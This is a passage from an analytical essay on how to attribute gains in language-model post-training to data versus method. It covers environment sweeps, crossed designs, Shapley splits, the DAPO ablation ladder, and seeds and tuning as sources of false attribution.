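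The team reports that every run in the environment sweep covers 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment, and that the model makes eight attempts at each. But 10,240 tasks and 8 environments allow at most 81,920 pairings, so the run with 8 environments must have used each pairing about three times or more. Runs with fewer environments therefore also had more repetition, and the sweep can't fully separate the two effects.

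The 25%, 16% and 7% figures come from a fit that is inconsistent with the same paper's raw scores, so a forecaster shouldn't use them in a model of progress until someone reproduces the sweeps.

### What makes two environments different

The number of environments means little without a rule for counting them. He and colleagues count two environments as different if their tools, the structure of their stored state, their responses to actions or their verifier interface differ. Under this rule, a new mathematics problem adds a task but not an environment. In the mathematics sweeps, all 256 environments were versions of a single Python tool. One version remembers variables between calls, another blocks a common numerical library, and another cuts off output after 200 characters.

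When the team varied only the random seeds that generate the tool's content, the exponent was 0.07, lower than for extra attempts. Someone who counted each seed as an environment could therefore report a huge increase in data that had almost no effect.

Their most convincing experiment on this point doesn't rely on a fitted curve. They kept the number of environments at 64 and changed the mix. For software engineering, the runs ranged from 64 versions of one code repository to 8 versions each of 8 repositories. Compute, updates and the number of tasks stayed the same, and the test used repositories that the model had never trained on. Success rose from 18.0% with one repository to 22.4% with two, 25.2% with four and 26.1% with eight. Success also rose from 28.1% to 36.5% when they replaced variants of one application with more applications, and from 24.0% to 31.3% when they did the same with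 websites, though the website comparison stopped at four sites.

In this experiment, success rose by 7 to 8 points while the method and the number of environments stayed fixed. The gain shrank with each doubling, and the experiment covered at most eight repositories or applications, so it can't show how much a hundredth would add.

The benefit of adding tasks also depends on the number of environments. When there were few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. A company that writes ten thousand new tasks for the same handful of websites might conclude that more task data no longer helps, when it needs more websites.

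He and colleagues also varied the source of the data, replacing part of each pool with newly generated material while holding the total fixed. They estimated that in an even mix, a generated environment was worth about 0.71 of an original one, a generated task 0.54 and a generated trace 0.34. Too much generated material made the model worse than the original data alone. Success fell 5% below that baseline when generated environments outnumbered original ones by about 9 to 1, generated tasks by about 3 to 1, or generated traces by only 1.4 to 1.

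Their explanation is that an environment is a program, so running it exposes errors, whereas traces sampled from a model reproduce that model's mistakes. This is plausible, but a generator had also produced the 256 Python environments in the "original" pool, and the mathematics problems were synthetic. The ratios therefore compare one generation process with another and provide little evidence about the value of human-made data.

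### The same slopes under PPO and GRPO

So far the method has been GRPO. An effect of data measured under one method is useful for separating data from method only if it carries over to another. He and colleagues repeated the mathematics sweeps with PPO:

| Model and method | Environments | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B, PPO | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
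| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B, PPO | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

For the larger model, doubling the environments cuts the reducible loss by 25% under GRPO and 24% under PPO. The differences between the two methods are within the margin of error.

If the exponent for environments had been 0.41 under GRPO and 0.10 under PPO, going from 64 to 256 environments would have cut the reducible loss by 43% with GRPO and 13% with PPO. What the new environments contributed would then depend on the method.

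If the exponents are equal, the fourfold increase in data cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion under both methods. In the fitted curve, a better method would lower K, and more data would raise D. If a new method cuts K by 20% and the new environments cut the reducible loss by 43%, together they cut it by about 55%, in whichever order the developer adopts them. A company could then measure the effect of its new data with the old method and the effect of its new method with the old data, and combine the results. Only the proportional change in reducible loss is the same under both methods, so the new data can still add more points under one method than the other if they start from different scores.

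Equal exponents don't show which method is better, because one method could have a higher loss than another at every number of environments and still improve at the same rate.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of methods. PPO and GRPO both sample from the current model and learn from right and wrong answers, so one might expect them to respond similarly to new data. RFT differs more from both, and He and colleagues didn't test it. In Chaudhry's experiment, moving from the easy problems to the mixed ones improved RFT by 3.7 points, almost as much as it improved GRPO. That is compatible with similar responses, but curating the problems hurt RFT more. It is also unclear how much the agreement between PPO and GRPO proves, because the exponents conflict with the calibration.

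### When more environments help

In *Agent-World* (April 2026), Dong, Lu and colleagues varied the number of environments up to a much larger total. They had AI agents collect real data from the web on thousands of themes, such as products or services, and write tools for searching and changing that data. After filtering, they had 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. They trained models with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 of these environments, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with none to 38.5% with all of them. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 500 environments, and further environments added less.

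The zero-environment point in this sweep is a model without the training, and its 18.4% average matches the average of the scores that Dong and colleagues give elsewhere for untrained Qwen3-8B on the same four tests. The 20-point rise from zero therefore includes the benefit of training itself. Some of the gain could come from their recipe's first step, which fine-tunes the model on 40,000 traces from a stronger ByteDance model before reinforcement learning. The rise from 10 environments upwards is better evidence for the effect of adding environments.

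The average also depends heavily on one test, web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. That gain alone accounts for 10 of the 20 points. The trained 8B model did worse than the untrained one on some other tests. On one part of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark that also includes the web search test, its score fell from 90.2% to 83.3%. Choosing a different four tests would have produced a flatter curve.

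A sweep like this isolates the effect of the number of environments only if the number of tasks and training samples stays the same at every point. If 1,978 environments bring more tasks and longer training than 10 do, the curve measures the combined effect of all three. He et al. took care to match tasks and samples, which is the main advantage of their design despite the problems with their fits.

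### When more environments hurt

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (August 2026) found that adding environments can make a model worse. They collected 200 environments with image inputs, including Sudoku, Othello, mazes and chess puzzles. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, on sets of increasing size, each containing the smaller ones. They tested every model on new instances of the 20 environments that all the sets shared, and on 30 environments that none of the models trained on.

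With a fixed total of 7,680 training samples, performance fluctuated as environments were added. To rule out too little training per environment as the cause, the team repeated the experiment with 256 samples per environment, so that compute grew with the number of environments. Success on the shared environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. Success on unfamiliar environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 and fell to 23.6% with 160.

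The fall on the shared environments is more surprising. The model trained with 160 environments had as many samples from each shared environment as the model trained with 40, but did 24 points worse on them. Something about the other 120 environments seems to have interfered.

Zhu and colleagues tested for interference directly. They made two versions of each of six environments, one presenting the state as text and the other as an image. They trained a separate model on each environment, and then one model on all six. In the text versions, the joint model's average score was 69.5%, against 70.4% for the separate models, a relative loss of 1.3%. In the image versions, it was 43.2% against 48.4%, a relative loss of 10.7%. The training updates for different environments also pointed in opposite directions more often in the image versions than in the text versions.

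This may explain much of the difference from the other sweeps. The environments in *Agent-World* communicate in text, as do most of those that He and colleagues used. The environments' content also differs. A model that learns to use one version of a Python tool probably gets better at using another, but learning Othello might do little for Sudoku. Zhu and colleagues also used a 4B model, half the size of the one in the other two studies' main sweeps, and a larger model might have more capacity for unrelated skills. None of the studies tests these explanations against each other.

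At a fixed budget, which environments the developer chooses can matter more than how many. Zhu and colleagues selected 30 of the 200 by listing the abilities each one requires, then adding environments that brought new abilities, resembled the chosen ones little and produced few conflicting updates. They compared this set with 30 environments drawn at random across categories and with all 170 that were available for training. Every run used 7,680 samples and the same GRPO settings. These are the scores on the 30 unfamiliar environments:

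| Training environments | Single-turn tasks | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 at random | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Training on either the random set or the full set left the model worse at multi-turn tasks than it was before training. With 256 samples per environment, 5.7 times as much data as the selected set, the full set's scores rose to 20.5 and 9.8, still slightly below the selected set's. A selection made with the 4B model also worked for an 8B model and a model from another family.

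The selected set may not be the best available, however. In the sweep with 256 samples per environment, the ordinary set of 60 environments scored 36.4% on unfamiliar environments, far above the 21.0% in the table. It had twice as many samples, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues say that all these tests use the same 30 environments, so either the scores are calculated differently or simply using 60 environments beat their selection method.

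### Making the same data harder

Zhu and colleagues also changed the difficulty of the data while keeping the same set of environments. At first, the model received text descriptions of each image, hints and a statement of the rules. As it improved, the training program removed these aids in stages and made the puzzles bigger within each stage. Compared with training on the same 30 selected environments at full difficulty, this raised single-turn success on the training environments from 37.7% to 45.0%. On unfamiliar environments, single-turn success rose only from 21.0% to 22.1%, but the multi-turn score improved more, from 12.2 to 16.8.

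Removing the aids contributed more than enlarging the puzzles. The aids let a model that could not yet read the images earn some reward, which GRPO needs to learn. A method with a less demanding training signal might have made this feature of the data less necessary.

### Demonstrations: source, mixture and teacher

The experiment is simpler for supervised fine-tuning because the method doesn't choose or generate its own training text, so the developer can swap one training file for another.

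In *CoRT*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) taught a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to use a Python tool, applying the same fine-tuning method to two sets of traces. For the first set, they prompted DeepSeek R1 to solve problems with several pieces of code and kept 800 solutions. For the second, they used only 30 problems and manually inserted hints wherever the model began a long calculation without Python or started to double-check Python's arithmetic. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 77.5% on five mathematics tests. It averaged 81.8% after training on the 800 traces and 77.8% after training on the 30.

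The hand-made set barely improved test scores, but it cut the length of the model's answers by about 30%. When the team used the resulting model to generate more solutions, kept the good ones and trained on 830 examples in total, accuracy rose to 81.3%, close to the first set's score, with 40–50% fewer tokens on one of the tests. Comparing the two sets only by accuracy would miss the main thing the hand-made examples taught, which was to give shorter answers.

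The choice of demonstrations also affected later reinforcement learning. The team distilled each 32B model into a 1.5B model and trained both small models with the same method, GRPO. The model descended from the prompted traces improved from 50.5% to 58.3%, while the one descended from the hand-corrected traces started slightly higher, at 51.2%, but reached only 56.4%. An experiment that changes only the reinforcement learning data can therefore give different results depending on which demonstrations were used earlier.

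The largest public study of this kind is *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on data for reasoning models. The team split dataset construction into steps, including choosing sources of questions, mixing those sources, filtering the questions and choosing a model to write the answers. At each step they built several versions of the dataset, fine-tuned the same small model on each, and used the best version in the next step.

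Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture of eight or sixteen. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek R1, even though R1 scored higher on some of the target benchmarks, so a teacher's benchmark score is a poor guide to the value of its traces. Filtering out bad answers made no significant difference. The final set had 1.2 million examples, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on it solved 53% of the competition mathematics problems in AIME 2025.

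Going step by step keeps the number of experiments manageable, but each result then depends on the choices made earlier. The best mixture of sources with one teacher might not be the best with another. The comparisons also cover only fine-tuning on traces, and questions that suit a student copying a teacher could be too easy or too hard for GRPO.

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) did a similar comparison for general instruction-following data. The team took two public collections, the fine-tuning mixture from Tülu 3 and Hugging Face's SmolTalk, and had a language model label every example by type of task and by the quality of the question and the answer. They used the labels to build a new mixture from both, which had 14% fewer examples than either source and matched or beat them on key benchmarks. The improvement came entirely from better selection of existing examples,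 which the procedure convention would count as an algorithmic improvement.

Newer collections have since replaced these. The institute behind Tülu 3 later built the demonstrations for Olmo 3, and Hugging Face replaced SmolTalk with a second version. The role of demonstrations has also changed. They were the whole of post-training in *OpenThoughts*, whereas *Agent-World* used its 40,000 traces only to get the model started and put most of the effort into the environments and the 5,000 synthesized tasks for the reinforcement learning that followed.

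## Changing both and dividing the joint gain

The experiments so far changed one ingredient and held the other fixed. A developer who has changed both needs a crossed design, which means training a model on every combination of old and new. Take the developer whose overhaul raised its score on held-out tasks from 40% to 65%. Suppose it now trains the two missing models, from the same base model and with the same compute:

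| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 40 | 45 |
| New data | 55 | 65 |

The new data alone adds 15 points and the new method alone adds 5, which makes 20. Together they add 25. The other 5 points are the interaction, and they appear only when the developer makes both changes:

interaction = both − new data only − new method only + neither

Here that is 65 − 55 − 45 + 40 = 5. The interaction is positive when the two changes help each other, for example when harder prompts give GRPO more groups with mixed results to learn from. It is negative when both changes fix the same problem. If the old verifier accepted many wrong answers and the new method's main strength was tolerating bad rewards, a better verifier would leave little for the method to improve. With a joint score of 57% instead of 65%, the interaction would be −3.

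### Which change gets the interaction

If the developer credits the data first, the data gets 15 points for the rise from 40 to 55, and the method gets 10 for the rise from 55 to 65. If the developer credits the method first, the method gets 5 points and the data gets 20. Both accounts use the same four scores and add up to 25, but the whole interaction goes to whichever change is credited second.

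Ablation studies involve the same choice, often unstated. Adding each change to the old recipe gains 15 and 5 points, a total of 20, which is less than the joint gain of 25. Removing each change from the finished recipe loses 20 and 10 points, so if each team claimed the points that would be lost without its work, they would claim 30 points in total. Khatri and colleagues ran both kinds of ablation, which is one reason a design choice could look important in their early baseline but unimportant in their finished recipe.

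The usual way to remove the dependence on order is the Shapley value, which comes from the branch of game theory that studies how players should share what they win together. For each change, it takes the gain in score at the moment the change goes in, and averages that gain over every possible order:

| | Data | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | 15 | 10 |
| Method first | 20 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 17.5 | 7.5 |

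Averaging each change's contribution over all the orders in which the changes could be made gives shares that always add up to the joint gain. Two changes that contribute equally in every combination get equal credit. Other fields use the same method when several inputs change at once. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on banks' loss forecasts, recommends averaging over orders because with a single order, the credit each input gets for the interaction depends on an arbitrary choice.

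With two changes, the Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so the data gets 15 + 2.5 = 17.5 points and the method gets 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. The equal split is an accounting convention that can't be derived from the four scores. It also doesn't answer some practical questions. A competitor that adopted the new method but still had the old data would gain 5 points, not 7.5. A developer that lost the right to use the new data would lose 20 points, not 17.5. It therefore helps to publish the four scores alongside a Shapley split.

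The split also depends on how many changes the developer counts. Suppose "new data" means new prompts and new verifiers, and the 5 extra points appear only when the prompts, the verifiers and the update rule are all new. If the developer counts these as three changes instead of two, each gets a third of the 5 points instead of half. The method's share falls from 7.5 to 6.7 and the data's total rises to 18.3, although no score has changed. A company that describes its data work in finer detail than its method work can therefore increase the credit given to data without meaning to.

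The size of the interaction also depends on the unit. In the example, new data multiplied the success rate by 1.375 and the new method multiplied it by 1.125. If the two proportional gains were independent, the joint score would be 40 × 1.375 × 1.125, or 61.9%. By that standard the interaction is only 3.1 points. If the joint score had been 62%, a researcher would report a small positive interaction in points but none in ratios. Compute multipliers can also be infinite when a change raises the ceiling, and an average that includes an infinite value is useless.

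Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied Shapley values to the history of image classification. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its training compute, number of training images and year, then averaged each input's contribution over all six orders in which the three can be changed. Between AlexNet (2012) and ViT-H/14, a much later vision Transformer, they attributed 43.7% of the improvement to algorithms, 44.4% to compute and 11.9% to data. The share for algorithms ranged from about 25% to 71%, depending on which two models they compared. Measuring accuracy in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, moved the shares by less than three percentage points.

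The split took little compute because the formula gave the result for every combination, so nobody had to train a 2012 design on a later budget. But the formula defines "data" as the number of images and "algorithms" as whatever improved over time, so cleaner labels or better-chosen images would count as algorithms. In post-training, where data quality matters more than quantity, a formula of this kind would attribute most of the data work to algorithms.

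### Seven model recipes on seven text collections

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), discussed earlier with the three-term convention, has the fullest grid of real training runs, though for pretraining. It combines seven public model recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, which gives 49 combinations. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The text collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text improves a model.

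Each compute multiplier was based on the smallest budget at which a new combination matched the reference combination's score. At 10^19 operations, the multipliers were 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model recipes.

Their conclusion that the two gains are mostly independent comes from a smaller budget, 3.16 × 10^18 operations. They modeled each score in the grid as the sum of one number for the recipe and one for the text, which accounted for 88% of the variance.

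Their own yearly figures make that conclusion hard to accept, at least for compute. If the gains were independent, the two multipliers would multiply. Patel and Han also measured the joint gain directly, by comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 text with the 2025 recipe on 2025 text:

| | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer text | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Newer recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both, if independent | 1.87 | 44 |
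| Both, as measured | 1.57 | 15 |

The measured joint gain is about a third of what it would be if the gains from text and recipes were independent. The stated uncertainty is too small to explain the gap. Patel and Han estimate a joint gain of 1.49 to 1.65 times a year, which compounds to between 11 and 20 times over six years. Even the low ends of their ranges for text and recipes, compounded over the same period and multiplied together, give 26 times.

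In compute terms, the two kinds of progress overlap a good deal. If both separate multipliers start from the 2019 combination, a developer who already had the 2025 text would gain a factor of only about 1.25 from the 2025 recipe, not 3.7, and one who already had the recipe would gain about 4 from the text, not 12. Averaging over the two orders of making the changes, on a logarithmic scale because multipliers multiply, gives about 7.0 for text and 2.1 for recipes, which multiply to the joint gain of 15. Data therefore contributed much more than model recipes at this scale, but combining their separate multipliers would count some of the savings twice.

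A simple sum can explain 88% of the variance despite this large overlap partly because variance explained is not very sensitive to interaction. In the running example, the interaction is a fifth of the joint gain, yet a simple sum of a data effect and a method effect explains 98% of the variance among the four scores, because the data effect is so large. The 88% also can't be compared directly with the multipliers, which measure compute rather than scores. Equal steps in score turn into equal compute savings only if every combination's score rises along the same straight line as compute grows, and real curves bend. Finally, the 49 scores came from one run each, so the unexplained 12% mixes interaction with noise in unknown proportions.

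Patel and Han's runs were small, and they expect many model improvements to help only in larger models or on longer texts. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Both effects would shrink the lead of data at the frontier. Their measure also does not count efficiency gains from changes in some recipes that make a model cheaper to run. They give the limits of small scale as part of the reason their joint rate of 1.57 a year is far below the threefold yearly gain that Anson Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining software.

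Tuning is a second limit. They searched mainly over the peak learning rate, and for the 2025 recipe they used the rates that its developers had published for small models. They say that the true uncertainty in the recipe multipliers is larger than their error bars. A badly tuned cell in a crossed design distorts the interaction as well as the separate effects. If a developer tunes hyperparameters only for the finished combination, the mixed cells will score too low and the changes will seem more dependent on each other than they are.

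The third limit is the benchmark, which consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in English. Training on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes code, patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, gave much worse results on it than training on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because little of that material helps with questions in ordinary web prose. They expect tests of coding or problem solving would give very different numbers. Their grid also leaves out expert-written and synthetic data, which make up much of post-training data.

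### Preference data crossed with DPO and PPO

A crossed design is harder to build in post-training because not every method can use every dataset. Any network can train on any text, but DPO needs pairs of answers, RFT needs a way to check answers, and PPO with a reward model needs preference data for the reward model as well as prompts for the language model. For some cells of the grid, the experimenter must first decide how to convert data made for one method into data another can use.

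*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for preference learning. The study uses old models and predates the spread of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but it is still a useful example because the team varied so many parts of the training setup. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, and scored every model on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

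The abstract of "Unpacking DPO and PPO" ranks preference data first, with improvements of up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness. The choice of algorithm comes second, with PPO ahead of DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. These figures have different baselines, which weakens their common use as evidence that data matters more than method. The 8% is the gain of a model trained by DPO on good preference data over the same model before any preference training, so it includes whatever DPO itself contributed. The 2.5% and 1.2% are differences between two methods on the same data.

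What the team actually ran was several partial grids:

| What varied | Method | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 preference datasets | DPO only | 14 |
| 5 preference datasets | DPO and PPO | 10 |
| Size of the reward model, its preference data, and the prompts | PPO only | 8 |
| 4 reward models and 3 sets of prompts, tested on school mathematics | PPO only | 12 |

Only the second row crosses data with method. To keep the comparison fair, the team cut the larger datasets to about 61,000 examples and gave both methods the same labelled pairs. PPO also took its prompts from the same dataset. These are the average scores; the starting model averaged 56.8:

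| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (users' votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange (votes on a question site) | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF (human annotators) | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

The five datasets rank in the same order under PPO and DPO, and the gap between the best and the worst is 6.3 points under each. In this grid, data clearly matters more than the choice of method. Moving from HH-RLHF with DPO to UltraFeedback with PPO gains 4.4 points. Changing only the data gains 3.2, changing only the method gains 0.1, and the interaction is 1.1. The Shapley split is 3.75 points for data and 0.65 for method. If the starting data is Chatbot Arena instead, the joint gain is 7.5 points and the interaction is zero. Whether there is an interaction therefore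 depends on which dataset is treated as the "old" one, although differences this small could also be noise.

A ranking like this also depends on the range of options the experimenters tried. One of the five datasets made the model worse than no preference training with either method, while both methods were among the best available. A grid with five good datasets, one excellent algorithm and one broken one would have ranked method first.

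Data and method also interact much more strongly in individual skills than the averages suggest, because the differences largely cancel out across skills. On truthfulness, PPO scored 8.0 points below DPO with Nectar but 2.2 points above it with UltraFeedback. On reasoning, PPO scored 5.4 points above DPO with Nectar but 1.0 point below it with Chatbot Arena.

The eight PPO combinations contain a full three-way grid, in which the benefit of a larger reward model on GSM8K depended on the preference data. When both reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, replacing the 13-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the score from 53.0% to 58.0%. When both were trained on a larger mixture of preference data, the score rose only from 51.0% to 51.5%. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the bigger model fitted some of the noisier examples in the mixture. An ablation that tested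 the bigger reward model only on the mixture would have found almost no benefit for mathematics.

The base model can matter as much as the data or the algorithm. When the team replaced some of the general prompts with mathematics and coding prompts, the best Llama 2 model lost 0.4 points on average. A Llama 3 model lost 6.9 points after the same replacement, mostly because its reasoning score fell sharply.

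### Two more small grids

Chaudhry's experiment also contains a crossed design, but the division goes the other way. Moving from RFT on easy problems (65.9%) to GRPO on mixed ones (78.8%) gained 12.9 points. Using mixed problems added 3.7 points with RFT and 4.5 with GRPO, so the interaction is 0.8 and the Shapley split is 4.1 for data and 8.8 for method. Chaudhry preregistered the hypothesis that mixed problems would help both methods, and on average they did. The method looks important here mainly because RFT barely trained the model. The change in data was also modest, since both sets held 100 counting problems of the same type.

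*SEAL* (2026) reports a case in which almost the whole gain is interaction. The system trains agents to call software tools, and it combines two changes to an ordinary reinforcement learning setup. The first selects help for recovering from errors as training proceeds, instead of fixing the help in advance, which is a change to the environment. The second weights the model's attempts in each update according to a diagnosis of what went wrong, which is a change to the method. These are the average scores on four categories of tool-use tasks:

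| | Uniform weighting | Weighting by diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed help | 34.75 | 35.50 |
| Help selected during training | 34.50 | 40.25 |

The selected help lowered the score by 0.25 points on its own, and the new weighting raised it by 0.75. Together they raised it by 5.5 points, of which 5.0 came from their interaction. The Shapley split is 2.25 points for the environment and 3.25 for the method, but the main result is not visible in that split: neither change was worth much without the other. A developer who tested each change separately would probably have dropped both.

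However, there was only one run per cell, and an interaction is noisier than an ordinary comparison because it combines four scores instead of two. If repeated runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction has a standard error of 4 with one run per cell, so a 5-point interaction would be hard to distinguish from zero. Four runs per cell would reduce the standard error to 2 but require 16 training runs. Comparing one old recipe with one new recipe takes only four runs in total to reach the same precision.

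There is also a theoretical reason to expect interactions when the method changes from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. According to *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026), supervised fine-tuning works best with a small number of well-chosen, challenging examples, and too many can weaken useful structure from pretraining, while reinforcement learning improves steadily with more data as long as the tasks are not too hard for the model. If that is right, enlarging a dataset could hurt a model under fine-tuning but help it under reinforcement learning. The evidence is a mathematical model, with experiments on synthetic data and GPT-2, so it is a reason to run the grid but only a weak guide to the size of the interaction in a modern model.

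### The step-by-step table in DAPO

Most papers on post-training methods report neither a grid nor a Shapley split. They add their improvements one at a time and print the score after each. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, give a well-known example. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, on mathematics problems and tested it on the AIME 2024 competition:

| Recipe | Score | Added by this step |
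|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Let unlikely tokens become more probable in one update | 38 | 2 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token, not every answer, equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

The gains in the last column add up to 20 points, but each technique's share depends on the order in which the techniques were added, and this is only one of 120 possible orders. The second and fourth rows are the clearest example because both deal with answers that run too long. Had the gradual penalty come first, it would probably have been credited with some of the other step's 6 points. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to hyperparameters, also distinguishes switching settings one by one from evaluating every subset, because only evaluating every subset captures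 interactions.

Dynamic sampling is the step that matters most for separating data from method. It discards the prompts that give GRPO no signal and keeps sampling others until the batch is full. This is a data choice inside a method, because it changes which prompts the model learns from but does not change the update rule. Under the three-term convention, the 8-point gain counts as algorithmic because the training program makes the choice, but any gain from filtering the file beforehand would have counted as data. So the classification of two-fifths of DAPO's improvement over GRPO depends on a detail of the software, even before considering the order in which the changes are made.

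The order of the changes probably inflated the gain credited to this step. Yu and colleagues observe that the share of prompts the model always solves keeps growing during training, so a filter that replaces those prompts should help more after four earlier changes have already improved the model. They also tried dynamic sampling on a baseline setting, where they describe the benefit as reaching the same performance sooner, a weaker claim than 8 extra points at the end.

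Their table doesn't show how much the rest of the data contributed, because every row uses the same 17,000 problems. The team collected these from the web and competition sites, then had a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer is an integer. A problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, now asks for the sum of the three integers in that expression, which is 19. The rewriting makes answers easy to verify and rewards more reliable, but no row shows what GRPO would score without it. In the headline comparison, DAPO scored 50, against the 47 that DeepSeek had reported for its own reinforcement learning on the same base model. Yu and colleagues used their own data as well as their own method, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the 3-point gain.

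A larger experiment from September 2026 gives some idea of how stable such steps are. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept one GRPO recipe fixed and compared eight ways of selecting or reweighting training samples, with 12 seeds each, on a 7-billion-parameter base model. Plain GRPO improved the average score on 12 benchmarks by 7.76 points. A DAPO-style filter added another 0.08 points (95% interval −0.67 to 0.82), and none of the other seven methods had a clear effect either.

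This does not refute the 8 points, because the filter was different in two ways. It kept only prompts with two or three correct answers out of five, so it threw away some prompts that GRPO could have learned from. It also did not refill the batch. DAPO's gain, if it is as large as the table suggests, may come from refilling, which uses extra sampling to find useful prompts, rather than from discarding. The models and tests differed too. Still, the result is a warning about short ladders of single runs, because a different selection method looked best in the first three seeds but fell below plain GRPO over all 12.

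These rankings also depend on the choice of test. Liang and colleagues rescored nine configurations of another model using a summary score made up mostly of mathematics benchmarks, with no logic puzzles. The new ranking was negatively correlated with the one from all 12 benchmarks. A ladder scored only on a mathematics competition, as DAPO's is, could divide the credit quite differently if it were scored on other skills.

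### What a full grid costs

Five changes that a developer can switch on or off independently have 32 combinations, and an exact Shapley split needs a score for each. DAPO's table needed six scores. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an agent's scaffolding, which was practical because each combination needed only an evaluation. Testing every combination is seldom practical for large training runs. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each ablation of their finished recipe. At that length, 32 runs with a single seed would take 512,000 GPU-hours, more than the 400,000 or so that their entire study used.

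One plan that needs fewer runs is to add each change separately to the old recipe and remove each separately from the finished one. For five changes this takes 12 runs, including the two recipes themselves. If the changes consistently help one another, the gain from adding a change to the old recipe is the least credit it could get, the loss from removing it from the finished recipe is the most, and its Shapley value lies between them. If the changes consistently overlap, the limits swap. The plan fails when some pairs help each other and others overlap. *More Is Not Always Better* found this mixture to be common among scaffolding components, and the interference between them reversed between an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model. Results from a grid of runs on a small model may therefore not carry over to the model the developer intends to release.

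The developer can also bundle the changes into one data package and one method package and run only the four cells of the running example. Even with four seeds per cell, this takes 16 runs, half as many as a single pass over 32 combinations. The results show how much of the 25-point gain comes from each package and how much from combining them, but not which prompts or which part of the update rule produced it. The developer has to decide before the first run which package includes a step like dynamic sampling.

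## Checks for a false attribution

A crossed design divides a gain only among the changes in the grid, so it can't detect any other cause. Suppose the new method in the running example came with a higher token cap, or the old recipe still used settings tuned for an earlier model. Even if all four scores were accurate, the method would get credit for points that came from the difference in token cap or tuning.

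Six hidden causes of false attribution are common in post-training research: unequal tuning, too few seeds, answer formatting, token caps, a base model trained on the test data, and results that hold for only one family of models.

### Tuning and seeds

Tuning is unequal when a new method gets a sweep but its baseline runs at default or published settings. The check is to give both the same number of tuning runs, choose the settings on problems outside the test set, and publish the score of every setting tried. In Chaudhry's sweep, the choice of settings changed RFT's score by about as much as GRPO's lead. Patel and Han did only limited tuning, which adds an unknown error to their multipliers for model recipes.

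A badly chosen setting can also make data look worse than it is. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in verifiers. In one study, randomly flipped rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That setup left out clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. When the researchers restored it in a short test, the model trained on flipped rewards scored about 6 points higher, so the method may have caused part of the damage attributed to the bad rewards.

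Chance affects a model's score both when the developer trains the model and when the model samples its answers to the test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the effect of sampling by testing nine small reasoning models 20 times each. Scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition varied by up to 15 points between seeds. The competition has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. One model's average score over seeds also varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

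Either a single score reported without its spread or a gain of only two or three questions is a warning sign. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten passes over a small test. But ten passes over a 30-question test still cover only 30 questions, and they don't measure how much the score varies between training runs. Checking that requires training each recipe with several seeds, which takes more compute.

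### Answer formats and token caps

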